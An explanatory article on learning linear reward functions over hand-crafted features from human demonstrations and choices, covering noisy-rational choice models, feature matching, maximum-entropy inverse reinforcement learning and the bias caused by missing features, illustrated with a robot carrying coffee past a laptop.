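# Linear reward models over hand-crafted features, and the problem of features left out

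## Rewards, features and weights

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from what they do. The person may show a robot how to do a task, push its arm onto a better course, or pick the better of two attempts. The method uses this input to construct a reward function, which is a rule that gives each state or outcome a number, higher for what the person wants more. In the traditional form, a designer first lists measurable aspects of the task, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, and the machine then learns how much each one counts. Roboticists still use this form. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), for example, apply it in *Asking Smarter Questions* to a simulated robot arm that carries a cup of coffee near a laptop. The weakness of this form is that a person may care about something that nothing on the list measures.

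### From a task to a reward function

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn to act to collect reward. A state describes the situation at one moment. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022), the state consists of the positions of a robot arm's joints and of the objects around it. An action is what the machine does next, such as moving each of the arm's joints at a chosen velocity. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. Given a reward function, a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

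Gleave and Toyer (2022) observe that it is often easier to specify an objective and let an algorithm find the steps than to write the policy directly, but the objective is hard to specify too. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use highway driving as an example. A driver trades off a safe following distance, the curb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Although both could drive, neither believed he could write down the numbers that set these trade-offs. They add that even if the goal is easy to state in English, such as the driver's "personal happiness", an algorithm can't use it unless it is written as a function of the state. In practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for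 Designing Reward Functions*, describe the same trial and error as common even among experts.

People can often demonstrate a task even when they cannot write down a reward function for it, so the reward is learned from their behaviour instead. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the problem of finding the reward function that observed, optimal behaviour optimises. Later versions, including Abbeel and Ng's, assume only that the person is trying to do well.

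A machine with the right reward function can work out new behaviour for a new situation, which gives it an advantage over one that imitates a person's actions. Highway traffic differs every time, so a copied sequence of steering movements would soon cause a crash. A more refined imitator can learn which action goes with which situation, but Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, argue that it learns a correlation without the reason behind it, and so works only in conditions like those of its training.

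Demonstrations are only one source of evidence. Mehta and Losey distinguish them from corrections, in which the person pushes, pulls or twists the arm to fix part of its motion, and from preferences, in which the person ranks whole trajectories. Bajcsy and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives*, treat a push on the arm as an observation about the objective that the person has in mind, rather than as a disturbance for the controller to resist.

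### Features and weights

Designers of reward functions summarise each state by a few features. A feature is a number that measures an aspect of a state or outcome on which the reward may depend. Features are needed because a robot arm has a continuum of states, and no person could supply enough evidence to set a separate reward for each one. In the coffee task of Merker and colleagues, the relevant features are the gripper's horizontal distances from the laptop and the human, its height above the table, and how upright it holds the cup.

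A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of k feature values in state s, and w is the list of k weights. Each weight sets how much one unit of its feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. The reward of a whole trajectory has the same form, with each feature's total along the trajectory in place of its value in one state. A policy's trajectories may vary from run to run, and the expected totals, usually discounted, are called feature expectations. The robot is given φ in advance and has to learn w, so it searches for k numbers instead of an arbitrary function.

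Shi and Knox explicitly separate choosing the features from fitting the weights. Their procedure starts with objectives such as "minimize passenger discomfort", which no instrument measures directly, and identifies measurable variables that can stand in for them. Only after selecting which variables to keep does it collect comparisons from people and fit the weights. Because the comparisons only set the weights on the selected variables, they cannot correct a bad selection.

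A designer defines a hand-crafted feature before learning starts, for instance with a formula for the distance between gripper and laptop. A learned feature is a function fitted to data, for instance a neural network trained to compute closeness to the laptop from the raw positions of the joints and objects. Merker and colleagues mention another source, a large language model that extracts features from a description of the task. People's input still sets weights only for the features it extracts. A linear reward can depend on the raw state in a very complicated way, because the features in its weighted sum can be learned functions that do so.

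### The mug and the laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee across a desk with a laptop on it. The owner of the mug and laptop cares about the length of the path, because a longer trip takes more time, and about whether the mug passes over the laptop, because the coffee might spill. The true reward then has two features. Path length has a weight of −1, and a marker that equals 1 if the mug passes over the laptop and 0 if it does not has a weight of −4. The arm can take either of two paths.

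| Path | Length | Passes over laptop | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 1 | (−1 × 4) + (−4 × 1) = −8 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | (−1 × 6) + (−4 × 0) = −6 |

Both totals are negative because both weights are negative. The detour scores higher by 2. This person would accept up to 4 extra units of distance to keep coffee off the laptop, and the detour adds only 2. Someone who minded the laptop less, with a weight of −1 on it, would score the direct path at −5 and the detour at −6, and so would prefer the direct path. The features and paths are the same for both people, so the robot must know a person's weights to choose the path that person prefers.

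### How people choose

To get from a person's choices back to the weights, a robot needs some model of how choices depend on rewards. People do not reliably pick the best option: they slip, get distracted or misjudge a distance. The usual model therefore treats them as noisily rational. Such a person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward:

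P(option) = exp(β × R(option)) / sum of exp(β × R) over all the options

This rule is also called Boltzmann rationality. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly reward affects choice. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, the person chooses completely at random when β = 0, and always takes the best option as β grows without limit.

With β = 1, the owner of the mug picks the detour with probability

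e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

and goes straight over the laptop the remaining 12% of the time. Only the difference between the two rewards matters here. Adding 100 to both would change nothing.

Setting β to 1 is mostly a choice of unit, not a strong claim about the person. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the reward. Weights of −2 and −8 with β = 0.5, for example, would produce the same 0.88. This change of scale preserves the ratio of the weights, which determines which path is better.

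The robot can now use the model to infer weights from the person's choices. Suppose it is sure of the weight on length but has two hypotheses about the weight on the laptop, −4 and 0. If the weight is −4, the person takes the detour with probability 0.88. If it is 0, the direct path scores −4 and the detour −6, so the probability of a detour is only 0.12. By Bayes' rule, one observed detour multiplies the odds in favour of −4 by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4, and a second independent detour brings the factor to about 55. If the true weight is −4, a robot that assumed perfect choices would rule it out the first time the person carelessly took the direct path. Under the noisy model, that slip only divides the odds by 7.4.

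The person need not carry anything for this to work. The robot can display the two paths and ask which is better, and the formula again gives the detour a probability of 0.88. Applied to pairs in this way, the noisily rational rule is the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

when β = 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out the equivalence, and notes that for larger sets of options the same rule is the multinomial logit, a standard model in the study of discrete choice. The pairwise version is also the usual model of human judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's comparisons of their answers.

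There are respectable arguments for the exponential. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) considers a person who is content to fall short of the best reward by some amount on average. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the noisily rational one has the highest entropy, and in that sense adds no further assumption. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) retraces an older argument that starts from Luce's choice axiom, the core of which is that a person's relative liking for two options should not depend on what other options are available.

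That axiom also causes the model's most visible failure. If the mug's owner gets two more detours, each nearly identical to the existing one and just as long, the predicted chance of the direct path drops from 12% to 4%, even though the owner has no real new alternative. *LESS is More* tests this effect on people recruited online, who chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group, of 37 people, saw two extra routes on the right, where all the routes were similar. The noisily rational model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. A modified model that discounts similar routes predicted 47.5%, which did not differ significantly from the observed share. The group was small and the task artificial, but the noisily rational model erred in the direction the theory predicts.

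Bradley-Terry comparisons have exactly two options, so they avoid the problem of near-duplicates within each question. But they have less theoretical support. Pitis notes that for two options the axiom does not single out the exponential, because any rule in which the preference grows with the difference in reward would satisfy it. The 0.88 is a reasonable modelling convention, but rationality does not require it.

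### Additivity and completeness

Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a linear combination of known features. This involves two assumptions, either of which can fail while the other holds. The first, additivity, is that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so one more unit of a feature changes the reward by the same amount whatever the other features are. The second, completeness, is that the list of features covers everything the true reward depends on.

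Additivity fails if the mug is sometimes empty. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) includes a simulated cup of this kind, whose fullness can change what the person prefers. Add fullness to the list as a third feature, 0 for empty and 1 for full, and suppose that passing over the laptop costs 4 with a full mug and nothing with an empty one. Every relevant fact is now on the list, yet no set of weights fits:

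- An empty mug over the laptop costs nothing extra, so the weight on the laptop must be 0.
- A full mug away from the laptop costs nothing extra either, so the weight on fullness must be 0.
- A full mug over the laptop then also costs nothing extra, which is wrong by 4.

The designer can fix this without any new information about the world. One way is to multiply the two features to make a new one, "coffee over the laptop", and give it a weight of −4. Shi and Knox, following Ng and Russell, defend linear rewards on the grounds that the nonlinearity can go into the features. Another way is to replace the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the three features as input.

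A feature list that contains only path length is incomplete. Two paths can both have length 6 while one avoids the laptop and the other crosses it. Their true rewards are −6 and −10, but any rule whose only input is length must score them equally. Bobu and colleagues write in their 2022 paper on learning features that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, whether it combines them linearly or with a neural network. This suggests that a list is incomplete, however its features are combined, if two outcomes can agree on every feature and still differ in true reward. The laptop is a missing feature here, so a robot that watches its owner take the detour can explain the choice only in terms of length.

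Extra features do not make a feature set incomplete, because irrelevant ones can take a weight of 0. Merker and colleagues put an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker in their coffee scene as distractors. Distractors make learning harder, because the robot must find out from limited evidence that they are irrelevant, and a person demonstrating the task may happen to avoid the apple for no reason. Bobu and Wiggert's team consider an exhaustive list of features impossible for most real-world tasks, even for expert designers. Mehta and Losey make the same point with a robot that arrives on a factory floor to help assemble chairs and may not have been programmed with a feature for the angle of a chair leg.

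## Why reward learning used linear functions, and what linearity rules out

Abbeel and Ng's assumption of a linear reward over known features can fail in two ways, yet many early methods shared it. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists four of them from 2004 to 2009. Much of the appeal was that, with a linear reward, the average reward can be calculated from the average feature values, without going back to the individual trips. If the mug's owner takes the detour on 88% of trips and crosses the laptop on the other 12%, the average path length is (0.88 × 6) + (0.12 × 4) = 5.76, and the mug passes over the laptop an average of 0.12 times per trip. Multiplying these two averages by the owner's weights and adding the results gives the average reward, (−1 × 5.76) + (−4 × 0.12) = −6.24.

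The same step works for any policy when the reward is linear. The value of a policy π is the expected discounted total reward from following it, and Abbeel and Ng rewrite it in one line:

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and μ(π) is the list of the policy's feature expectations. The weights can move outside the expectation because they are the same on every trajectory and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The expected discounted reward therefore depends on the policy's behaviour only through μ(π) and on the person's preferences only through w. If the reward included the square of the path length, the average length would not be enough to calculate the expected reward, since the average of a square also depends on how much the lengths vary.

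### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights are. If the feature expectations differ slightly, the values differ slightly too. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that the robot's lie within a distance ε of them. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds a dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths,

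|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

as long as the weight vector has length (norm) at most 1. That condition only fixes the unit of reward. The mug owner's weights, −1 and −4, have norm √17, or about 4.1, so in those units the bound is 4.1ε. A robot that crosses the laptop on 17% of trips instead of 12% has feature expectations about 0.11 away from the owner's. The bound allows it to lose up to 0.46 per trip. It actually loses 0.10, because the shorter path makes up for some of the extra crossings.

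So a robot can do nearly as well as the expert without knowing what the expert wants, as long as it matches the expert's average on every feature. This avoided a basic problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which is that even a useless reward can be consistent with the expert's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell had characterised the set of reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition for a reward that depends only on the state, which is that in every state, the observed action must lead to next states whose expected value is at least as high as after any other action. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition because every value is then zero, and any other constant reward meets it too. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement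 Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, warn that a solver given only these constraints may return such a useless reward.

Ng and Russell already used linear rewards for state spaces that may be infinite. Abbeel and Ng's contribution was to drop the demand that the weights be right. Their algorithm needs an estimate of μ_E, which is an average over the expert's demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning method that can find the best policy for any weights. It then runs as follows:

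1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of norm at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, compute its feature expectations and return to step 2.

Step 2, the inverse step, finds a reward under which the expert outperforms the policies in the collection by as much as possible, and step 4 adds a policy that does well on that reward. When the loop stops, no weights of norm at most 1 put the expert more than ε ahead of every policy in the collection. The true weights also have norm at most 1, so at least one policy in the collection comes within ε of the expert on the true reward. The algorithm does not identify which one, so Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer inspect the policies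 and pick one. Alternatively, the machine can draw a policy at random at the start of each run and follow it to the end. With the right probabilities, this mixture's feature expectations come within ε of the expert's, and with k features it needs at most k + 1 policies.

For the mug, the two policies "always direct" and "always detour" have feature expectations (4, 1) and (6, 0). Mixing them with probabilities 12% and 88% reproduces the owner's (5.76, 0.12) exactly. A robot that matches these averages also repeats the owner's slips, carrying coffee over the laptop on 12% of trips. Its average reward is −6.24, while always taking the detour would give −6. Feature matching guarantees performance close to the expert's, but a robot that had found the right weights could do better than an imperfect expert.

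Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after a number of rounds of order

(k / ((1 − γ)²ε²)) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

and that the following number of demonstrations is enough to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k / δ)

The size of the state space appears in neither formula. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the complexity of the expert's policy does not matter either. The formulas are much more useful for showing how the required number of demonstrations grows than for predicting that number. With 15 features, a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible total reward, and 95% confidence, the second formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations. But when Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm in a driving simulator, also with 15 features, a single two-minute drive was enough to reproduce the driver's style, as far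 as they could judge by eye.

### Maximum entropy

Feature matching leaves an ambiguity of its own, since many different mixtures of policies can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle the choice with the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated feature totals on average, they take the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. When every action has a certain outcome, that distribution is

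P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z(w)

where f(path) is the list of the path's feature totals and Z(w) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. This is the noisily rational model with β = 1, applied to whole paths. Anyone who starts from feature matching and adds nothing else therefore arrives at the same formula as someone who starts from a model of human error.

The learner chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood is

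L(w) = w · f̃ − log Z(w)

where f̃ is the average of the feature totals in the demonstrations. The first term is linear in w and log Z(w) is convex, so L is concave. A learner that keeps moving uphill cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The uphill direction has a simple form:

∇L(w) = f̃ − (feature totals that the model expects under w)

If the owner crosses the laptop less often than the current weights predict, the weight on the laptop goes down. At the maximum, the observed and predicted feature totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds.

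In the mug example, this procedure recovers how often the owner takes each path, but not the true weights. With both weights at zero, the model gives each path a probability of one half, so the expected length is 5 and the expected number of crossings is 0.5. The owner's averages are 5.76 and 0.12, so the gradient is +0.76 for length and −0.38 for the laptop. Following the gradient to the maximum gives weights of 0.8 and −0.4. These correctly predict the detour 88% of the time, but the weight on length has the wrong sign, as if the owner liked long trips. The true weights of −1 and −4 fit the observations equally well, as does every other pair on the line 2w₁ − w₂ = 2, because the likelihood is concave but flat along that line. The mistake is harmless on this desk, but if two paths of lengths 4 and 6 both avoided the laptop, the robot would prefer the longer one.

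The guarantee therefore covers only the environment of the demonstrations. More varied demonstrations help. Watching the owner at the second desk would determine that the weight on length is −1, and the demonstration at the first desk would then determine that the weight on the laptop is −4. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, prove more generally that, for a linear reward over known features, observing optimal behaviour in sufficiently diverse environments recovers the reward up to a constant.

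Real problems have too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues make two passes through the states. The first works backwards from the possible end points and adds up the exponentiated rewards available down each branch, which gives the probability of each action. The second works forwards from the start and adds up the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying these visit counts by each state's features and summing the results gives the expected feature totals. When actions have random outcomes, computing the exact distribution generally takes too much computation, so the method uses an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

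Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS traces from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and fitted them to a road network of over 300,000 segments. A route's 22 features were the miles it covered on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and its number of straight crossings, left turns, right turns, hard lefts and hard rights. They used the same weights for all trips, regardless of destination. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, the team used a fifth of the rest for training and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

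| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The differences between maximum entropy and the other methods were statistically significant. Part of its advantage over the junction-by-junction model comes from dividing probability differently. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the same place, and one splits off at the first junction while the other two separate later. The junction model gives the first route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. Maximum entropy improved moderately on predicting the fastest route, but in nearly half of the trips the driver still departed from its prediction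 for more than a tenth of the distance. Some of the remaining error is unsurprising, because none of the 22 features covers the time of day or the traffic, and the model used one set of weights for drivers with different tastes.

### What few features save, and what they show

Abbeel and Ng compared how many demonstrations a linear reward learner and three methods that copied the expert's actions needed on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, gave each region one feature that marks whether the machine is inside it, and put rewards in a small number of the regions. A move failed 30% of the time and sent the machine in a random direction. The linear learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed, and it needed even fewer when it knew in advance which regions carried a reward. The comparison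 somewhat favors the linear learner, because the regions that define its features also define the true reward, so no relevant feature is missing.

The number of features matters less than Abbeel and Ng's formula suggests. Ziebart and colleagues note that the error in the estimated feature expectations grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the error in a policy's value cannot exceed the largest error in any single feature expectation, and the chance that at least one estimate is badly off rises slowly as features are added. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that a reward learned in one place carries over to any other place where the same features make sense.

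A short list of weights is also easy to read. In the driving simulator, one of Abbeel and Ng's demonstrations was "nice" and avoided collisions, while another was "nasty" and hit as many cars as possible. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the first and +0.234 for the second, so an engineer could tell from the weight that the second reward should not be used in a car. Ziebart and colleagues could express their taxi weights in seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. The weight on each kind of turn then became the delay a driver would accept to avoid it. They found a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every additional road segment.

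Such readings deserve some caution. The "nice" driver meant to prefer the middle lane to the left lane, but the weights for the two lanes were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, even if they mostly made sense. A weight can also be easy to interpret but wrong, like the positive weight on path length that gradient ascent found for the mug.

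Separate weight vectors over the same features can also describe differences between people. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) generated 20 unlabelled demonstrations on a small grid, half from travellers who preferred grass and half from travellers who preferred rocks. Their algorithm sorts the demonstrations into groups and fits one set of weights to each group with the maximum-entropy gradient. This gradient is observed minus expected feature counts, the same learning rule used in the taxi experiment nearly two decades earlier.

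### When features interact

Decision theorists had asked much earlier when a sum can represent preferences. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that, technical conditions aside, preferences over outcomes with three or more attributes fit a sum of one term per attribute if the trade-offs among any group of attributes do not depend on the levels of the rest. For example, a person who would walk ten minutes to save five dollars must be willing to do so in any weather. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), set out the stronger condition for choices under uncertainty, called additive independence. Preferences between gambles must depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels, taken separately, and not on which levels occur together.

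The mug that is sometimes empty violates this condition, because crossing the laptop costs its owner 4 only when the mug is full. Compare two robots, each of which carries a full mug on half of its trips:

| | Full mug | Empty mug | Average length | Share full | Share over laptop | Average laptop penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | Over the laptop | Detour | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Robot B | Detour | Over the laptop | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

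The two robots have identical feature expectations, so every linear reward over length, fullness and the laptop gives them the same value, but the owner would much rather have robot B. If the owner behaves like robot B, a learner can match the demonstrations perfectly in all three features and still behave like robot A. Feature expectations therefore capture everything that matters to the owner only if additive independence holds. Without it, Abbeel and Ng's inequality remains valid but doesn't apply to the owner's preferences, because no weights on these three features can represent them.

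The product feature "coffee over the laptop" averages 0.5 for robot A and 0 for robot B, so a learner that also matches this average can no longer confuse them. The hard part is knowing which products to add. A list of 20 features has 190 pairs, and 1,140 triples in case three features interact. If the designer adds all the pairs, the number of demonstrations required at 95% confidence rises about 14-fold under Abbeel and Ng's formula but only by about a third under the logarithmic bound, so data need not be the main obstacle. Either way, the weights become harder to interpret. The weight on "over the laptop" no longer shows how much the owner minds the mug being there, because that now also depends on the weights of the 19 products that include this feature.

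A linear reward can represent curves more easily than interactions between features. If the owner strongly minds the mug being 5 centimetres from the laptop, minds a little at 20 and not at all at 50, the designer can divide the distance into intervals and give each its own feature. Abbeel and Ng split the distance to the nearest car into ten features in this way. Slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a similar task to the mug example, in which a robot has to hold a cup upright without moving it above electronic devices. Its reward used about 95 yes-or-no features, including histograms of the distances to objects and of the orientation of the robot's hand, and features that distinguish electronic objects from others. A weighted sum over such intervals can follow a curve of almost any shape, but it cannot make the curve steeper when the mug is full unless another feature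 combines distance with fullness.

The extreme version of this approach gives every state its own indicator, which is 1 in that state and 0 in all others. Any reward that depends only on the state is then linear, even if it involves interactions, because "full mug above the laptop" is a separate state and can have its own weight. Abbeel and Ng say the same of using one feature per pair of state and action. But the indicators also remove the reason for having features. The feature expectations become discounted counts of visits to each state, so to match them the robot has to visit each state as often as the expert did. It learns nothing from a demonstration about states the expert never reached. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, the learner would have to set 16,384 weights instead of 64. If someone moved the laptop to another corner of the desk, the robot would face states about which it had learned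 nothing.

Even one indicator per state can leave out what matters, because states that look the same in the machine's description of the world share an indicator. If that description omits how full a mug is, a full mug and an empty mug in the same position get the same reward.

### Early nonlinear rewards

Several researchers tried to make the learner find the combinations itself. Nathan Ratliff and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2007), started from a planner with a linear cost function and compared its routes with a teacher's. Where the routes differed, they fitted a simple classifier or regression to distinguish places on the teacher's route from places on the planner's. They added its output as a new feature and repeated the process. They applied the method to outdoor navigation and walking robots.

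In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Sergey Levine, Zoran Popović and Vladlen Koltun present an algorithm that starts with many simple component features and explicitly builds logical conjunctions of the ones that help to explain the demonstrations. "The mug is full and it is above the laptop" is such a conjunction, so the algorithm could construct the missing product for the designer. A year later, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, the same researchers replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. In their model, states with similar features tend to have similar rewards, and the model also estimates how relevant each feature is. Vroman's *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014) also moves from a linear function of known features to more general functions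 of them.

In each of these methods, the reward has the form g(φ(s)), where the data determine g but a designer supplies φ. The methods relax additivity but still assume that the feature list is complete, so none of them can make up for a list without the laptop. They do make it easier to get close to a complete list, because the designer can include more inputs and be less selective when the data determine which ones matter. Deep inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network for g, has the same limit as long as its inputs are hand-crafted.

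### Tests with the wrong features

The harm done by a missing interaction depends on the task, and Kusaka and colleagues measured it in a simulated building with eight zones. A leader sets the insulation and the airflow between zones, and a follower runs the heating and cooling for its own purposes. The leader does not know the follower's reward, so it infers the reward from the follower's behaviour in order to predict how the follower will respond to a change in the building. The standard model penalises the follower for the squared temperature deviation in each zone, which makes the reward linear in those squares.

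In the test of basis mismatch, the follower's true reward contained both squared deviations and products of the deviations in two different zones, but the leader's model had only the squares. The leader's average return, where a number closer to zero is better, was between −128.4 and −129.5. It was −129.6 when the model had the right features, so leaving out the products did not measurably reduce the return. A leader that ignored the follower's response got −153.2. Giving the model two or five product features that the true reward did not contain was nearly as harmless as leaving products out, with returns of −131.8 and −130.9 respectively.

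These results rest on only a few random seeds per condition, and the score measures how well the leader does, not how accurately it recovered the follower's reward. In the mismatch test, a comparison method with access to the follower's true reward scored between −155.8 and −171.4, well below the method that had to estimate the reward with the wrong features. Kusaka and colleagues explain that the true reward produces very steep gradients, which lead the optimisation into poor solutions, while their own method makes the problem smoother by discarding the directions in weight space that the data barely constrain. A good return under the wrong features is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward was close to the true one.

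Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They fixed the weights of three features at 1, when the true values were 8, 3 and 8, and the return hardly changed, at −129.9. The follower's behaviour varied least along these three features, so the wrong weights had little effect on the leader's decisions in this building. All the products the leader lacked also combined temperatures that it could already observe. The tests concern additivity, and a reward that depended on something other than the recorded temperatures and control actions would pose a different problem.

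## How a missing feature distorts what is learned

A robot that lacks a feature has to fit a person's choices using only the features it has, and this can make the weights on those features wrong. Suppose the owner of the mug takes the detour on 88% of trips, and the robot's list contains only path length. The detour is 2 units longer than the direct path. With β = 1 and a weight w on length, the noisily rational model predicts a detour with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²ʷ). This equals 0.88 when w = +1, so the robot learns a weight of +1 on length, although the owner's true weight is −1.

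The error does no harm at this desk, where the robot takes the detour the owner would want. But in a kitchen with no laptop, the robot would take the longer of two paths, while the owner would usually take the shorter one. The robot would prefer a path of 20 units to both.

More data does not solve the problem. If the laptop were a feature, observations at a second desk could correct a wrong weight on length. With length alone, +1 is the only weight that fits, so further trips at this desk only make the robot more certain of it. If half of the observations come from this desk and half from the kitchen, the owner takes the longer path on half of the trips, and the best-fitting weight is 0. The robot then treats length as irrelevant, although the owner dislikes it equally in both rooms.

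Testing the robot on new trips at the desk would not reveal the mistake either, because the length-only model predicts the 88% exactly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that has low test error but leads to poor behaviour once a machine optimises it.

### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. For linear models, *Long Story Short* (2021) defines it as the difference between two regression coefficients. One comes from a "short" regression that includes only the observed variables, and the other from a "long" regression that also includes the unobserved ones.

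For the mug, write ℓ for path length and c for crossing the laptop, with true weights w₁ and w₂. The straight line that best predicts c from ℓ has some slope d, so c = a + dℓ + e, where a is a constant and e is the part of c that has no correlation with ℓ. Substituting this into the true reward gives

R = w₁ℓ + w₂c = (w₁ + w₂d)ℓ + w₂e + constant

A learner that has only ℓ therefore gives it the weight w₁ + w₂d. At the desk, c falls from 1 to 0 as ℓ rises from 4 to 6, so d = −0.5 and the learned weight is −1 + (−4 × −0.5) = +1. The remainder e is zero for these two paths, so the formula agrees exactly with the noisily rational model.

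The bias is the product of how much the person cares about the missing feature and how strongly that feature varies with a known one, as *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025) also derives for a linear model. It is therefore large only if the person cares a lot about the missing feature and the two features vary together. With a weight of −1 on the laptop, the robot would learn a weight of −0.5 for length, which has the right sign but is half the right size. With −2 it would learn 0, and with anything stronger the learned weight would be positive. Correlations of this kind are common in robotics because a path that avoids something is usually longer than one that does not.

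### Shrunken weights

A missing feature distorts the weights even if it is uncorrelated with the known ones. Suppose someone moves the laptop at random, so that it lies under the short path on half of the trips and under the long path on the rest. The slope d is now 0, so the formula predicts no bias. When the laptop is under the short path, the owner takes that path 12% of the time, as before. When it is under the long path, the short path is better by 6, and the owner takes it 99.8% of the time. Overall, the owner takes the short path on 56% of trips. The length-only robot fits this with a weight of −0.12, about an eighth of the true size.

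The formula doesn't account for the shrinkage because it describes a regression on rewards, but the robot observes only choices. Without a laptop, the owner would take the short path 88% of the time. Putting the laptop under the long path can raise this by at most 12 percentage points, while putting it under the short path lowers it by 76. The two effects cancel in the reward but not in the probabilities, so the owner appears to choose more randomly. The robot can infer only the product of β and the weights from choices, so it can't distinguish a small weight on length from a low β here.

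The noisily rational model can be derived from hidden influences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) models a person who adds random noise to each option's reward and picks the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a slightly skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities take the noisily rational model's exponential form, with every reward difference divided by the scale of the noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses normal noise and divides the difference by √(σₐ² + σ_b²), where σₐ and σ_b measure how much unobserved influences vary each option's reward. A learner that ignores this denominator learns reward differences that are too small.

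Shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not change which path is best, but some weights may shrink more than others. If the robot learns about path length at the desk where the laptop moves, and about tilting the mug at an empty table, only the weight on length shrinks. The robot will then accept overly long paths to keep the mug upright.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends systematically controlling hidden factors when collecting preferences, because strong correlations between features can ruin generalisation. Moving the laptop at random does this and changes the learned weight from +1 to −0.12, so the robot would at least take the shorter path in the kitchen. But a designer who thinks of moving the laptop could usually also add it to the feature list.

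### Teaching risk

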